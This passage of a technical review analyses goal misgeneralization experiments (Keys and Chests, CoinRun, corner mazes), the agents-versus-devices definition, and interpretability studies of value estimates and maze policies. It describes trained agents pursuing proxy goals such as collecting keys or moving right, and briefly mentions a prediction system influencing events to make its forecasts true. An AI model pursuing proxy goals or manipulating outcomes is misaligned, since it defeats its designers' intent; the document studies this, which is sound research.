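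Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The rules stayed the same. In a maze with $K$ keys and $C$ chests, an agent can open at most $\min(K, C)$ chests, so the limit is the number of keys in training and the number of chests at test.

In training, the agent needed every key, because leaving one behind meant leaving a chest unopened. The game gave no reward for collecting keys, but PPO still reinforced it, because the value estimate correctly rose when a new key let the agent open one more chest. At test, collecting another key wasted time if the agent already held enough for the remaining chests.

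Langosco and colleagues observed that an agent trained on the "many chests" mazes went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. A commenter on Barnett's proposal had doubted that this would happen if the agent could see the whole maze, but the agent in this experiment could.

Occasionally, the agent turned toward the keys displayed in its own inventory and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them, leaving chests unopened. The display only showed keys it already had. A row of unused keys in the corner would have been rarer in training, when chests were plentiful and keys were soon used to open them. The agent may have kept trying because it had no memory. If its position doesn't change, the image doesn't either, and the network produces the same action probabilities.

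The inventory episodes are good evidence that the sight of a key attracts the agent even when the key is useless. They are also partly capability failures, because an agent trying to gather as many keys as possible would do badly by standing at the edge of the maze and reaching for keys it can't collect.

### What the spare keys cost

Collecting spare keys doesn't lower the total reward of an episode if the agent still opens every chest in time. It only delays the reward, and the discount factor used here, 0.999, reduces the value of delayed reward only slightly. Suppose an agent holds enough keys and one chest worth 1 point remains, 20 steps away. If the agent goes straight there, the chest's discounted value is $0.999^{20}$, or about 0.98. If it first spends 100 steps on spare keys and ends up equally far from the chest, the value is $0.999^{120}$, or about 0.89. The detour multiplies the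 value by $0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$, a loss of just under 10%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same detour would have reduced the value by 63%.

Langosco and colleagues also plot the agent's average return during training, which is much lower on the "many keys" test mazes than on the "many chests" training mazes. But return depends on how much reward each kind of maze offers, and they give only the ratio of keys to chests, not the number of each. The invented numbers below show how this affects the comparison.

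| Maze | Keys | Chests | Most chests the agent can open | Spare keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Test, with the two numbers swapped | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Test, with the same number of keys | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the group swapped the numbers of keys and chests between training and test, the attainable reward is the same in both kinds of maze, and the gap in returns comes from the agent's behavior. If they kept the number of keys and cut the number of chests, even a perfect agent would earn half as much at test. The published ratios are consistent with both versions. Dividing each return by the largest possible return for its mazes would make the two curves comparable.

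Even if the attainable reward is equal, collecting spare keys would not by itself produce a large gap in return. If the plotted return is the plain sum of rewards, it falls only when chests stay closed. The agent could have run out of time, got stuck at its inventory or stopped looking for chests once it had the keys. If the return is discounted, a 100-step detour lowers it by only about 10%, which is too little to count as "much lower". The low return therefore suggests some failure beyond a preference for collecting keys first, but the plot doesn't show which.

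### All the keys first, or keys for their own sake

Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests. A reader of the 2021 post suggested instead that the agent collects all the keys and then opens all the chests, and asked whether the agent did go on to open every chest when it did not get stuck at the inventory.

For most of an episode, both descriptions predict that the agent will go from key to key and open any chests it runs into, because chests open on contact. The predictions differ once no keys are left in the maze. An agent that only cared about keys would then wander, while one that fit the other description would head for the remaining chests.

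Training gives some support to the reader's version. Whenever the agent picked up the last key in a training maze, it held at least one key and at least one chest was still closed, so all the reward it could still earn came from chests. PPO therefore had many opportunities to train the agent to go to a chest when no keys were left to collect. The agent may not have needed to learn this well, because there were so many chests that it would often have run into one anyway. The reported behavior also fits the reader's version, since collecting all the keys "before opening the last chest" implies that the agent did, at least sometimes, open the last chest.

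The low test return is the main evidence on the other side, because an agent that opened every chest in time would still get the full reward, only later. But that return is hard to interpret without knowing how many chests the test mazes held. Barnett's suggested comparison with two hand-written agents would have helped, as would a count of the chests the agent opened after collecting the last key, but Langosco and colleagues report neither.

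On the published evidence, the reader's description is at least as good for episodes in which the agent does not get stuck. The error is also milder under that description, because the agent would still have the intended goal of opening chests but would take an unnecessary step first. Its discounted return would be a few percent below a perfect agent's, which hardly meets the requirement that the agent earn little reward. The case for goal misgeneralization is stronger in the inventory episodes, where the agent leaves chests closed for the sake of keys, though its skill also fails there.

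### Direction, location, appearance and means

In 2021, Langosco and Sharkey sorted the proxies into three kinds and put CoinRun and the corner maze under "action space proxies". The 2022 paper drops this label and treats direction and location as separate kinds, for a total of four.

| Kind of proxy | Experiment | Match with the reward in training | What changes at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | CoinRun | Practically perfect | The coin moves |
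| Location | Maze with cheese | Perfect, or partial in the region sweep | The cheese moves |
| Ambiguous appearance | Maze with a yellow line | Perfect for both color and shape | Color and shape belong to different objects |
| A means valued as an end | Keys and Chests | Partial, since a key pays only through a chest | Keys outnumber chests |

This separation addresses the objection that going to the corner is too complicated for the first label. An agent can follow "move right" in the same way at every point of a level without knowing where it leads, whereas "go to the upper right corner" has an end point and requires different moves at different turns of the maze.

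The group's general explanation, that proxies are simpler or denser than the intended goal, fits some of the four kinds better than others. Density, or how often the agent can achieve the proxy, helps explain CoinRun and Keys and Chests, where the agent collects keys on the way to each chest. It doesn't help explain the yellow line, because the color and the shape belong to the same object and the agent reaches both at once. Only the ease with which the network picks up each feature could determine which one the agent pursues there. Density doesn't help explain the corner maze either, since the agent reaches the corner once per episode, exactly when it reaches the cheese.

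Another factor on Langosco and Sharkey's list, which fits the keys well, is that an agent is more likely to pursue a proxy instead of the true reward if the reward is hard to predict without the proxy. A chest gives reward only when the agent holds a key, so any good prediction of reward in this game has to take keys into account, and a network that has learned to predict reward has learned to value keys. Langosco and Sharkey also suggested that where the reward is hard to predict, a larger network might be less prone to goal misgeneralization because it can model the reward better. None of the four experiments tests this, because they all used the same kind of network.

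The kinds also differ in how strongly a corrective level would act on the agent. If the coin or the cheese is moved, an agent that pursues the proxy can lose its whole reward for that level. With the yellow line, the designers first have to choose between color and shape, and then an agent that goes to the wrong object can also lose its whole reward. A maze with spare keys is a much weaker correction. If the agent collects every key and then opens every chest, the delay reduces its reward by only around 10% for a detour of 100 steps. Such a maze barely distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal, so training on a few of them would give the agent little incentive to stop collecting spare keys.

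## How goal failures were told apart from capability failures

An agent that fails when the image contrast changes and one that runs past a moved coin both earn little reward, but in their ICML talk Langosco and colleagues describe only the second as capable and goal-directed. The two failures also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how its surroundings respond to actions and one of reward. Improving the first should reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is biased, it also makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

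Goal failures and capability failures are hard to separate outside reinforcement learning. An image classifier trained on cows in Alpine pastures will typically fail to recognize a cow on a beach, and it is unclear whether it lost an ability or had only learned to detect grass. Langosco and colleagues argue that the two are easier to separate in reinforcement learning, because skills roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to understanding the reward.

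The 2019 discussion of *2-D Robustness* raised an objection that still applies, which is that any failure can count as success at some odd objective. If an agent's objective is defined as whatever reward its behavior maximizes, every agent is perfectly skilled at its own objective and no failure counts as a capability failure. A definition that separates goal failures from capability failures therefore has to allow for systems that have no goal.

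### The 2022 definition

In 2021, Langosco and Sharkey relied on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. On this view, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. The 2022 paper measures whether the description helps by comparing two probabilities, using a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

Write $\tau$ for a path, the sequence of situations and actions in one episode. The first probability, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is how likely the path is if some goal-seeker produced it. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is how likely it is if a "device" produced it, meaning a fixed rule that turns inputs into actions without optimizing anything. Both are weighted averages, or mixtures:

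$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

Here $R$ runs over possible reward functions and $d$ over possible rules. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each one is before anyone has seen the path, and they add up to 1 on each side. According to the definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and

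$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

holds on average for the paths it takes in the test environment.

Averaging over goals partly answers the objection that someone can invent an odd goal to fit any path perfectly. If the list has 400 equally weighted goals, the mixture includes only 1/400 of the probability that each goal assigns to the path, even when one goal fits perfectly. A goal-based description therefore wins only if it predicts the path well enough to offset the number of goals on the list.

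Researchers get $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$ by running the rule $d$ in the environment. Of the several options for $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$, a common one makes a path's probability proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, so paths with more reward are more likely. Another is to train an agent on $R$ and record how it behaves, which Langosco and colleagues call usually intractable. One of their training runs took 30 GPU hours, so training an agent for each of 100 candidate goals in CoinRun would take about 3,000 GPU hours.

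The same quantities give a posterior distribution over goals, meaning how plausible each goal is after seeing the path:

$$p(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,p(R).$$

This posterior is needed for more than the formal definition uses it for. Suppose an agent heads straight for a moved coin and dies on a saw just before touching it. Its reward is zero, and its path may well look goal-directed. Read literally, the formal definition would count this as goal misgeneralization, although the agent was pursuing the intended goal. The paper's verbal definition excludes this case by requiring that the agent appear to optimize a different reward, and the posterior is needed to check that.

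The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the 2022 paper by Shah and his colleagues, states directly that the model must have the capabilities the intended goal requires and that its behavior must fit some other goal instead. The definition also applies outside reinforcement learning. It involves no calculation with mixtures, so researchers have to establish what the model is capable of by other means.

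### Goal-seekers and fixed rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg asked when it makes sense to call something an agent. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. They also point out that the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, plays well even without looking ahead, and that "it wants to win" describes the network far more briefly than a list of its weights. A system can therefore count as an agent even if it only reacts to the current situation, as the memoryless CoinRun agents do.

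They tested the method on a grid with walls and four colored balloons. An experimenter moved a triangle around the grid, and the calculation then compared goal-seekers with devices. Each possible goal was one of the four balloons. A device responded only to the kind of cell ahead and to its own last move, giving 24 situations and more than $10^{14}$ possible rules. Both goal-seekers and devices could make mistakes. A goal-seeker took a best move with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other move with probability $\epsilon$, and the calculation averaged over all values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1.

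With equal initial odds for agents and devices, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

Any particular long path has a tiny probability, so it is easier to compare the natural logarithms of the probabilities. The explanation with the logarithm closer to zero is the better one.

| Path of the triangle | $\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Better description |
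|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | −37.5 | −18.0 | Device |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | −45.6 | −20.1 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | −11.3 | −18.2 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | −72.0 | −83.5 | Agent |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | −92.1 | −64.5 | Device |
| 100 random moves | −144.1 | −141.6 | Device, narrowly |

The detour to the blue balloon still counts as goal-directed because the balloon was hard to reach, and a rule based only on what is one cell ahead predicts the route even less well than goal-seeking does. The classification can depend heavily on assumptions. When Orseau and colleagues allowed goal-seekers to switch goals, $\log p_{\text{agt}}$ for the path that changes direction halfway rose from −92.1 to −30.3, and the path was reclassified as an agent's.

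The devices included a simple turning rule, but the list of goals did not include avoiding walls, which is another way one could describe the wall-follower's behavior.

### Four scripted paths

For the 2022 paper, Laurent Orseau applied the method to a 20 by 20 grid, following a specification by Langosco and Krueger. The script fixes one start cell $s$ and one goal cell $g$, which represent the training conditions. It also draws a random start for each path and, for two of the four kinds of path, a random position for the actual goal.

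| Kind of path | Actual goal | How the script builds the path | $\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | $p(\text{agent} \mid \tau)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | $g$ | Shortest route to $g$ | −5.7 | −20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Random cell | Shortest route to $g$ | −14.1 | −30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | $g$ | Random moves for 50 steps | −72 | −69 | 0.0674 |
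| Robust agent | Random cell | Shortest route to the actual goal | −10.5 | −30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second kind imitates the Maze agent that went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The third represents an agent that has memorized one route from $s$ to $g$ and moves randomly anywhere else. If it happens to reach that route, it follows it to the goal.

Langosco and colleagues let the goal-seekers aim for any accessible cell and weighted these cells equally. The devices respond to whether the cell ahead is empty, a wall, the start or the goal. As in the 2018 paper, both goal-seekers and devices make mistakes at some rate, and the calculation averages over the possible rates. Unlike in that paper, goal-seekers cannot switch goals.

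The posterior depends only on the gap between the two logarithms. For the goal misgeneralization path, the gap is $-14.1 - (-30) = 15.9$, so

$$p(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-15.9}} \approx 0.9999999.$$

The odds are about 8 million to 1 in favor of an agent, and the published probability of 0.9999 is truncated. For the capability failure, the rounded values −72 and −69 give $1/(1+e^{3}) \approx 0.047$. The published 0.0674 corresponds to a gap of 2.63, which is consistent with values that round to −72 and −69.

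The capability failure scores low because no goal predicts random moves. Guessing uniformly among four moves gives the 50 random steps a probability of $(1/4)^{50}$, whose natural logarithm is −69.3. The device mixture does about as well as guessing and the agent mixture slightly worse, so neither explains the path, and the low score rests on odds of only about 14 to 1 in favor of the device mixture. The other three paths follow the shortest route, which can be predicted from the destination, while a rule that uses only information from one cell ahead does not determine many of the turns.

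The comparison in the table separates the capability failure from the rest, but the misgeneralizing agent and the robust one both get 0.9999. The misgeneralizing agent's low reward distinguishes it from the robust one. Langosco and colleagues do not report the posterior over goals for these paths, although it should single out $g$ for the misgeneralizing agent and the actual goal for the robust one.

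### How much the test establishes

A script, rather than a trained network, generated these paths. It sends its goal-seekers along shortest routes, so the data were bound to fit the agent mixture's assumption that goal-seekers mostly take the best moves. A trained agent takes detours, hesitates and occasionally gets stuck. The script also models capability failure only as random movement, which differs from the behavior of an agent that keeps pressing against a wall or one that plays well for half a level and then dies.

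The published values have no measure of spread. The script generates the same number of paths of each kind, but the paper doesn't give that number. The paper also links the logarithms to its four example paths, although the definition requires an average over many paths.

The group never computed the mixtures for CoinRun, Maze or Keys and Chests. In CoinRun they classified episodes by how they ended, which is practical but does not apply the formal definition. The gridworld result therefore supports using the definition to draw the distinction, but only indirectly supports the claim that the CoinRun agent is goal-directed.

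The choice of devices also affects the comparison. In the gridworld, goal-seekers have the full map and can compute the best route, whereas a device receives only one cell, so when the goal-seekers win the comparison, it is partly because they have more information. A trained Procgen network receives the whole image and retains nothing from earlier steps, so it is a fixed rule from images to action probabilities. If the list of devices included every such rule, it would include the network, and the result would depend on the initial weight given to that rule.

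### Would "always move right" count as a goal?

This case matters for CoinRun but isn't worked out in either the 2018 or the 2022 paper, so what follows is an inference from their formulas. In this example, a system crosses one row of an open 20-by-20 grid, from the left edge to the right edge, in 19 moves.

If all 400 cells are possible goals, practically only the last cell in the row predicts this path, because it makes "right" the single best move at every step. That goal has 1/400 of the weight. On the device side, the system is in the same situation at every step, with an empty cell ahead and a last move to the right. A quarter of all rules respond to this by moving right again. With roughly equal allowances for mistakes on both sides, the odds of agent to device are

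$$\frac{1/400}{1/4} = \frac{1}{100},$$

so the system counts as a device with a probability of about 99%.

The 2018 formula of Orseau and colleagues treats devices differently, averaging over every possible mix of probabilities for the four moves in each situation. The probability of $n$ identical moves is then $6/[(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)]$ for a device, compared with $1/[N(n+1)]$ for the agent mixture with $N$ goals. For $n = 19$, the odds in favor of the agent mixture are $77/N$.

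| Number of possible goals | Probability of "agent", 2022 setup | Probability of "agent", 2018 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4, including the last cell in the row | about 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 400 | about 0.01 | 0.16 |

The same straight path can count as the behavior of an agent or of a device, depending on how many goals are on the list and how the calculation treats rules. The 2022 definition allows rewards for actions, so the list could include the goal "earn a point for every move to the right". The behavior would then appear on both sides of the comparison, and the weights alone would determine how it is classified.

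The CoinRun agent has to get past saws, enemies and chasms, so a rule that predicts its path must include a response to each. If the path involves $k$ different situations, and the rule needs a particular one of four moves in each, only $1/4^k$ of all rules fit. At $k = 5$ this is 1/1024, less than the 1/400 for the right goal. By this estimate, an agent that handles five or more kinds of situation in the specific way needed to reach the end would count as goal-directed. An agent that only follows the rule "move right, and jump if something is in the way" would still count as a device, although it would also run past the coin.

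The Maze agent is easier to classify. At a wall, the route to the corner sometimes turns left and sometimes right, and a rule based only on the next cell can't predict which. The scripted test imitates this kind of path, so it doesn't test the CoinRun classification, which is the most open to doubt.

### Stated limits and later measures

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is of limited practical use, because choosing sensible weights over goals is generally hard and the calculation soon becomes infeasible in large, complex environments. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since a system of several agents fits neither group naturally. In 2021, Langosco and Sharkey had already acknowledged that better categories might replace the distinction between goal and capability failures.

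Later researchers developed other measures. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses one that resembles the earlier idea but scores a policy instead of a path. It describes two ways of drawing policies at random, one of which favors more goal-directed policies. The score is the policy's probability under that method divided by its probability under the other.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how well a given goal predicts a policy's actions. In the standard setting, the method considers policies that pursue the goal with varying degrees of reliability and picks the degree that best predicts those actions. For CoinRun, researchers could calculate one score for the goal of reaching the coin and another for reaching the end of the level, and compare them. They would still have to work out what a near-optimal player does in each level.

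*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates capability from goal-directedness in another way, by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than random choice. An agent with poor skills can score high if it makes full use of them. If this measure were applied to CoinRun with the coin moved, an agent that ignored the coin would still score above 0 for pursuing it, because it would sometimes hit the coin by accident, while a random player rarely gets far enough to do so.

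### Conditions and suggested causes

Langosco and colleagues consider two conditions necessary, and each corresponds to one half of their definition. The first is varied training levels. Without enough variety, the agent's path on new levels would not look goal-directed. The second is a proxy that later separates from the reward, and the policy's rewards imply this condition. The policy received high reward in training, so whatever it was pursuing there must have coincided with the intended goal, and the two must no longer coincide at test, where it receives little reward.

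This argument assumes that the agent pursues the same objective in training and at test. A network could instead go for the coin when the coin is next to a wall and do something else when it isn't. Its test behavior then need not match any proxy that worked in training, unless the whole conditional pattern counts as a single goal.

Langosco and colleagues call the two conditions weak, because almost every real task requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. An agent trained under both conditions may still learn the intended goal. Langosco and Sharkey point out that the problem is difficult because nothing in training distinguishes the coin from the end of the level, so it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to settle on the coin.

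Research outside these experiments gives some support to the suggested causes, that proxies may be simpler or denser than the intended goal. Earlier studies had found that neural networks tend toward simple functions and often rely on shortcuts in their data. To support the density explanation, the 2022 paper cites 2010 work by Satinder Singh and others, who noted that agents with limited experience or computing power often collect more of the true reward if they train on a proxy. An agent that rarely reaches the true reward learns little from it, but a proxy that it reaches often can guide it toward the same place.

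The paper compares goal misgeneralization to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them caring more about food and love than about their number of descendants. The comparison illustrates how easier goals can take the place of a demanding one, but it is weak evidence about neural networks because evolution differs greatly from PPO. The researchers left the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn for later experiments.

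### Inferring rewards from behavior

A related problem occurs in inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that infinitely many reward functions may be consistent with the same behavior. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh later divided the causes of this ambiguity into two classes.

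Uncertainty about an agent's reward falls into two classes. The first is harmless here. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so no behavior can reveal the difference. In the second, two rewards lead to the same behavior in every situation observed so far but would lead to different behavior elsewhere. Amin and Singh showed that observing the agent in other environments can reduce this second kind of uncertainty.

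Goal misgeneralization can arise from the second class, except that the agent, rather than the observer, cannot tell the rewards apart. During training, the agent receives rewards with no indication of whether they are for the coin or for reaching the end of the level. Training on a level where the two rewards differ helps distinguish them, just as a new environment does for the observer.

The definition's posterior over goals is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so researchers who use it to study a finished agent face the same limits. On ordinary CoinRun levels with a moved coin, the posterior would be split among "move right", "reach the end" and "go to the tall wall", because all three predict nearly the same path.

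### Reward misspecification and mesa-optimization

Reward misspecification, the designers' mistake in CoastRunners, can show up in training, while goal misgeneralization becomes visible only out of distribution.

Goal misgeneralization and a misspecified reward can produce the same behavior. If CoinRun's designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end of the level because the coin was always there, the agent would also run past a moved coin. It would be succeeding according to its reward, and the mistake would be the designers'.

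Langosco and colleagues do not claim to have shown mesa-optimization, and goal misgeneralization can occur without it. The comparison with devices uses only behavior, so it can't show whether a network searches for actions by an internal objective or has learned only a set of reactions. They add that mesa-optimization could cause problems even if the internal objective is correct, because the network might pursue it by unwanted means. One of their examples is a prediction system that influences events to make its forecasts come true.

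## What the trained networks responded to

When an agent runs past a coin, its network may not have detected the coin, or may have detected it without this changing where the agent goes. The agent's moves look the same in both cases, so researchers have also examined the networks. The earliest of these studies predates the moved-coin experiment and at first seems to contradict it.

### A coin detector in an ordinary CoinRun agent

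In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied which objects in the image raised or lowered an agent's value estimate. They had trained the agent on the original CoinRun for about 2 billion steps, and it failed about one level in 200. Since the coin is the only reward, the value estimate amounts to the probability of finishing the level, discounted for the time it takes.

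They looked at the third of the network's five convolutional layers. Write $A(x)$ for the layer's activations, the numbers it produces for an image $x$, and $F$ for the rest of the network, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. Their method, called integrated gradients, raises all the activations gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each one contributes to the value estimate along the way:

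$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The contributions add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, the difference between the estimate for this image and the estimate when the layer's activations are all zero.

The layer has 32 channels, each a grid of activations that the network computes by applying the same pattern detector across the image. Hilton and colleagues combined the channels into a few features and checked which pieces of real game images activated each feature most. One feature responded strongly to coins, and others to saws or to enemies moving left. Usually, coins raised the value estimate and enemies lowered it. In one episode, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature.

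One test of whether the features affect behavior was to edit the network's weights so that later layers no longer received the saw feature. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels because of saws, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. The network must also have other ways of detecting saws, because the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels when the saws were invisible. A similar edit made the agent worse at avoiding enemies that moved left. Both edits concerned hazards, so they don't show whether the coin feature influences where the agent goes.

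Hilton and colleagues also pointed out that the contributions are hard to interpret because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. A network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The effect on ordinary levels is similar. If someone moved the coin away from the wall, however, the first network would add 1 point when the coin came into view and the second would add 3. We therefore can't tell from a positive contribution on ordinary levels how the network will respond to a coin elsewhere.

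They also observed that during training, coins never appear in the left half of the image, because the agent is always in the center and the coin is always ahead of it. In the moved-coin test, once the agent has run past the coin, the coin is in the left half, where no coin had appeared before.

"Understanding RL Vision" suggests that a network develops recognizable features only for things that vary in training, though it calls this hypothesis highly unproven. In a network trained on just 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized the number of steps left, and the features picked out irrelevant background objects. Full CoinRun varies the layout of objects, so detecting them is useful to a network, but the coin is always at the end of the level.

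### The same agent with moved coins

This published agent also ran past moved coins in the 2021 test. The CoinRun group applied the same analysis tools to those levels and found that the coin generally no longer contributed positively to the value estimate. No feature detected coins independently of their surroundings, though several included many coins mixed with saws or colored ground. The group called these results somewhat inconclusive because the network seemed sensitive to the coin in some way they couldn't identify.

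One commenter on their post raised several problems with the feature analysis. The moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version of the game, which lacks two gray squares that the original CoinRun shows in the corner of the image, so they differed more from the training levels than the group may have realized. The squares show the agent's speed, and one turns white when the agent is moving right at full speed. The coin feature that Hilton and colleagues found also responds strongly to that white square, so removing the squares could have changed the feature's activity for reasons unrelated to the coin's position.

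The commenter also pointed out that the group used the moved-coin levels both to choose the most important features and to measure how much each contributed. A coin feature that still contributed a little might have been left out because it was no longer among the most important. Choosing the features on ordinary levels and measuring them on moved-coin levels would have avoided this.

If the coin's contribution really does drop, the early layers may be responding less to a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers may be giving the same response less weight. The commenter thought both were probably happening. The example images can also mislead, because the method picks those that activate a feature most. A feature that depends only slightly on coins could still have coins in most of its examples.

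These objections weaken the case that the agent's network had no general coin detector, because either the change of game version or the method of selection could have hidden one. They don't affect the observation that the agent ran past the coins.

The group also tracked the value estimate through one episode in which the coin had been moved. The estimate may have responded to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall on the far right. This approach was more direct than sorting features, and the group expanded on it the following year.

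### Value estimates with and without a coin

For the 2022 paper, Lee Sharkey, with help from Langosco, compared the network's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Langosco and colleagues report that the average estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They conclude that the value estimate also tracked a proxy, the end of the level, instead of the coin.

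The images from the end of the level are the strongest evidence for this. The agent earns nothing at an end wall without a coin, so a high estimate of future reward there is plainly wrong. A flat response to coins in the middle of a level is not clearly an error, because if the policy runs past a coin on a side platform, an accurate estimate shouldn't rise much when that coin comes into view.

A comparison of averages can also miss small effects. The 950 images were divided among several stages, each with and without a coin, so variation between images could hide a slight rise when a coin was visible. Averaging could also hide an effect that appeared only in some settings, such as when a coin lay directly in the agent's path.

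Sharkey also made attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the value estimate. The method was simpler than the one in *Understanding RL Vision* and measured, for each pixel, how much the value estimate would change if that pixel changed slightly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin on both training and test levels. The maps sometimes highlighted the coin, enemies and saws too.

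The sign of an effect in the maps was often hard to interpret, and saws sometimes appeared to raise the value estimate. Langosco and colleagues therefore considered only the size of each effect, and concluded that the wall seems to matter more than the coin but that the coin might matter somewhat too. They also scaled each map by its own largest effect, so the wall and the coin can be compared within one image, but the coin's importance can't be compared between images.

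### Through the end wall

Sharkey and Langosco made the wall at the end of the level passable to test whether the policy also responds to it. They reasoned that if the policy followed the value estimate, the agent should stop at the wall or return to it after passing through. Instead, the agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. In the episode they show, the value estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the wall.

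Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned the proxy "move right", while the value estimate had learned "move to the wall". They think such a difference could cause goal misgeneralization even if the value estimate were entirely correct, so training the value estimate on better examples would not necessarily correct the policy.

The result does not rule out that the agent had never learned to turn back. Training episodes ended when the agent reached the coin, which was beside a solid wall, so it never had a chance to choose between staying at the wall and leaving it.

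If the value estimate is 9 beside the wall and 7 one step beyond it, PPO's one-step error for that step is $0.999 \times 7 - 9$, or about −2, so PPO would have made the step less likely if the agent had taken it in training. The agent never did, so PPO never used the high estimate beside the wall to train the policy to stay there.

An agent whose goal was to reach the wall, and which had always approached it from the left, would probably keep pressing right when it got there, go through and continue. Pressing right at the wall had never lowered its reward. An agent that only ever moved right would do the same. Running the test 114 times shows that the behavior is reliable, but doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of agent.

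The test rules out a policy that learned to stop at the wall or steer back toward it. A fork in the level could separate the remaining explanations. Both platforms would lead right, but only one would end at a tall wall. An agent drawn to walls should prefer that platform, and neither route would require it to turn around.

Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases in the policy and the value estimate. A simpler explanation is that the two have different tasks. Moving right is the best action at almost every point of a CoinRun level, so the policy needs little information about the distance to the end. The value estimate has to rise as the coin gets closer, so it needs some sign of the distance, and a tall wall is an obvious one. The two could therefore depend on different parts of the image even if they had identical biases.

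### A maze agent that often reaches the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) inspected an agent from the corner maze experiments in more detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They used 15 agents that Langosco and colleagues had already trained, one for each size of the region in the upper right where the cheese could appear. An agent of size $n$ had trained with the cheese on a random free square among the $n$ by $n$ squares nearest the corner. Walls also take up squares in the 25 by 25 game grid, so a region of size 5 has fewer than 25 places for the cheese.

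Most of the work concerned the agent of size 5, whose network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) had published many of the results earlier that year in a forum post of the same title.

Mini and colleagues tested whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner when it has to choose. In many mazes, the route to the corner passes the cheese, so collecting the cheese doesn't show which one the agent was seeking. They therefore kept only mazes with a decision square, a fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. They also excluded mazes with the cheese inside the training region. Of 10,000 randomly chosen mazes, 5,239 remained, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

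This figure is high for an agent that supposedly ignores the cheese, but it is an average over mazes of many sizes, and in a small maze the cheese can't be far from the corner. Plots the team added under the forum post show that the agent finds the cheese less often when the cheese is farther from the corner.

In some mazes the agent went to neither the cheese nor the corner. It also often stopped short of the corner, so "go to the corner" only roughly describes its behavior when it skips the cheese.

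To find out what determines the choice, Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns several measurements into a probability. It has the form

$$P(\text{reaches cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + b_3 d_3)}},$$

where $d_1$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, $d_2$ the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and $d_3$ the straight-line distance between those two points. A negative coefficient $b$ means that the agent is less likely to reach the cheese as that distance grows. With these three distances, all three coefficients were negative.

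| Distances used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predict that the agent reaches the cheese) | 71.4% |
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 77.3% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps and in a straight line | 75.9% |
| Cheese to corner, and steps from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| Cheese to corner, and straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| All three | 82.4% |

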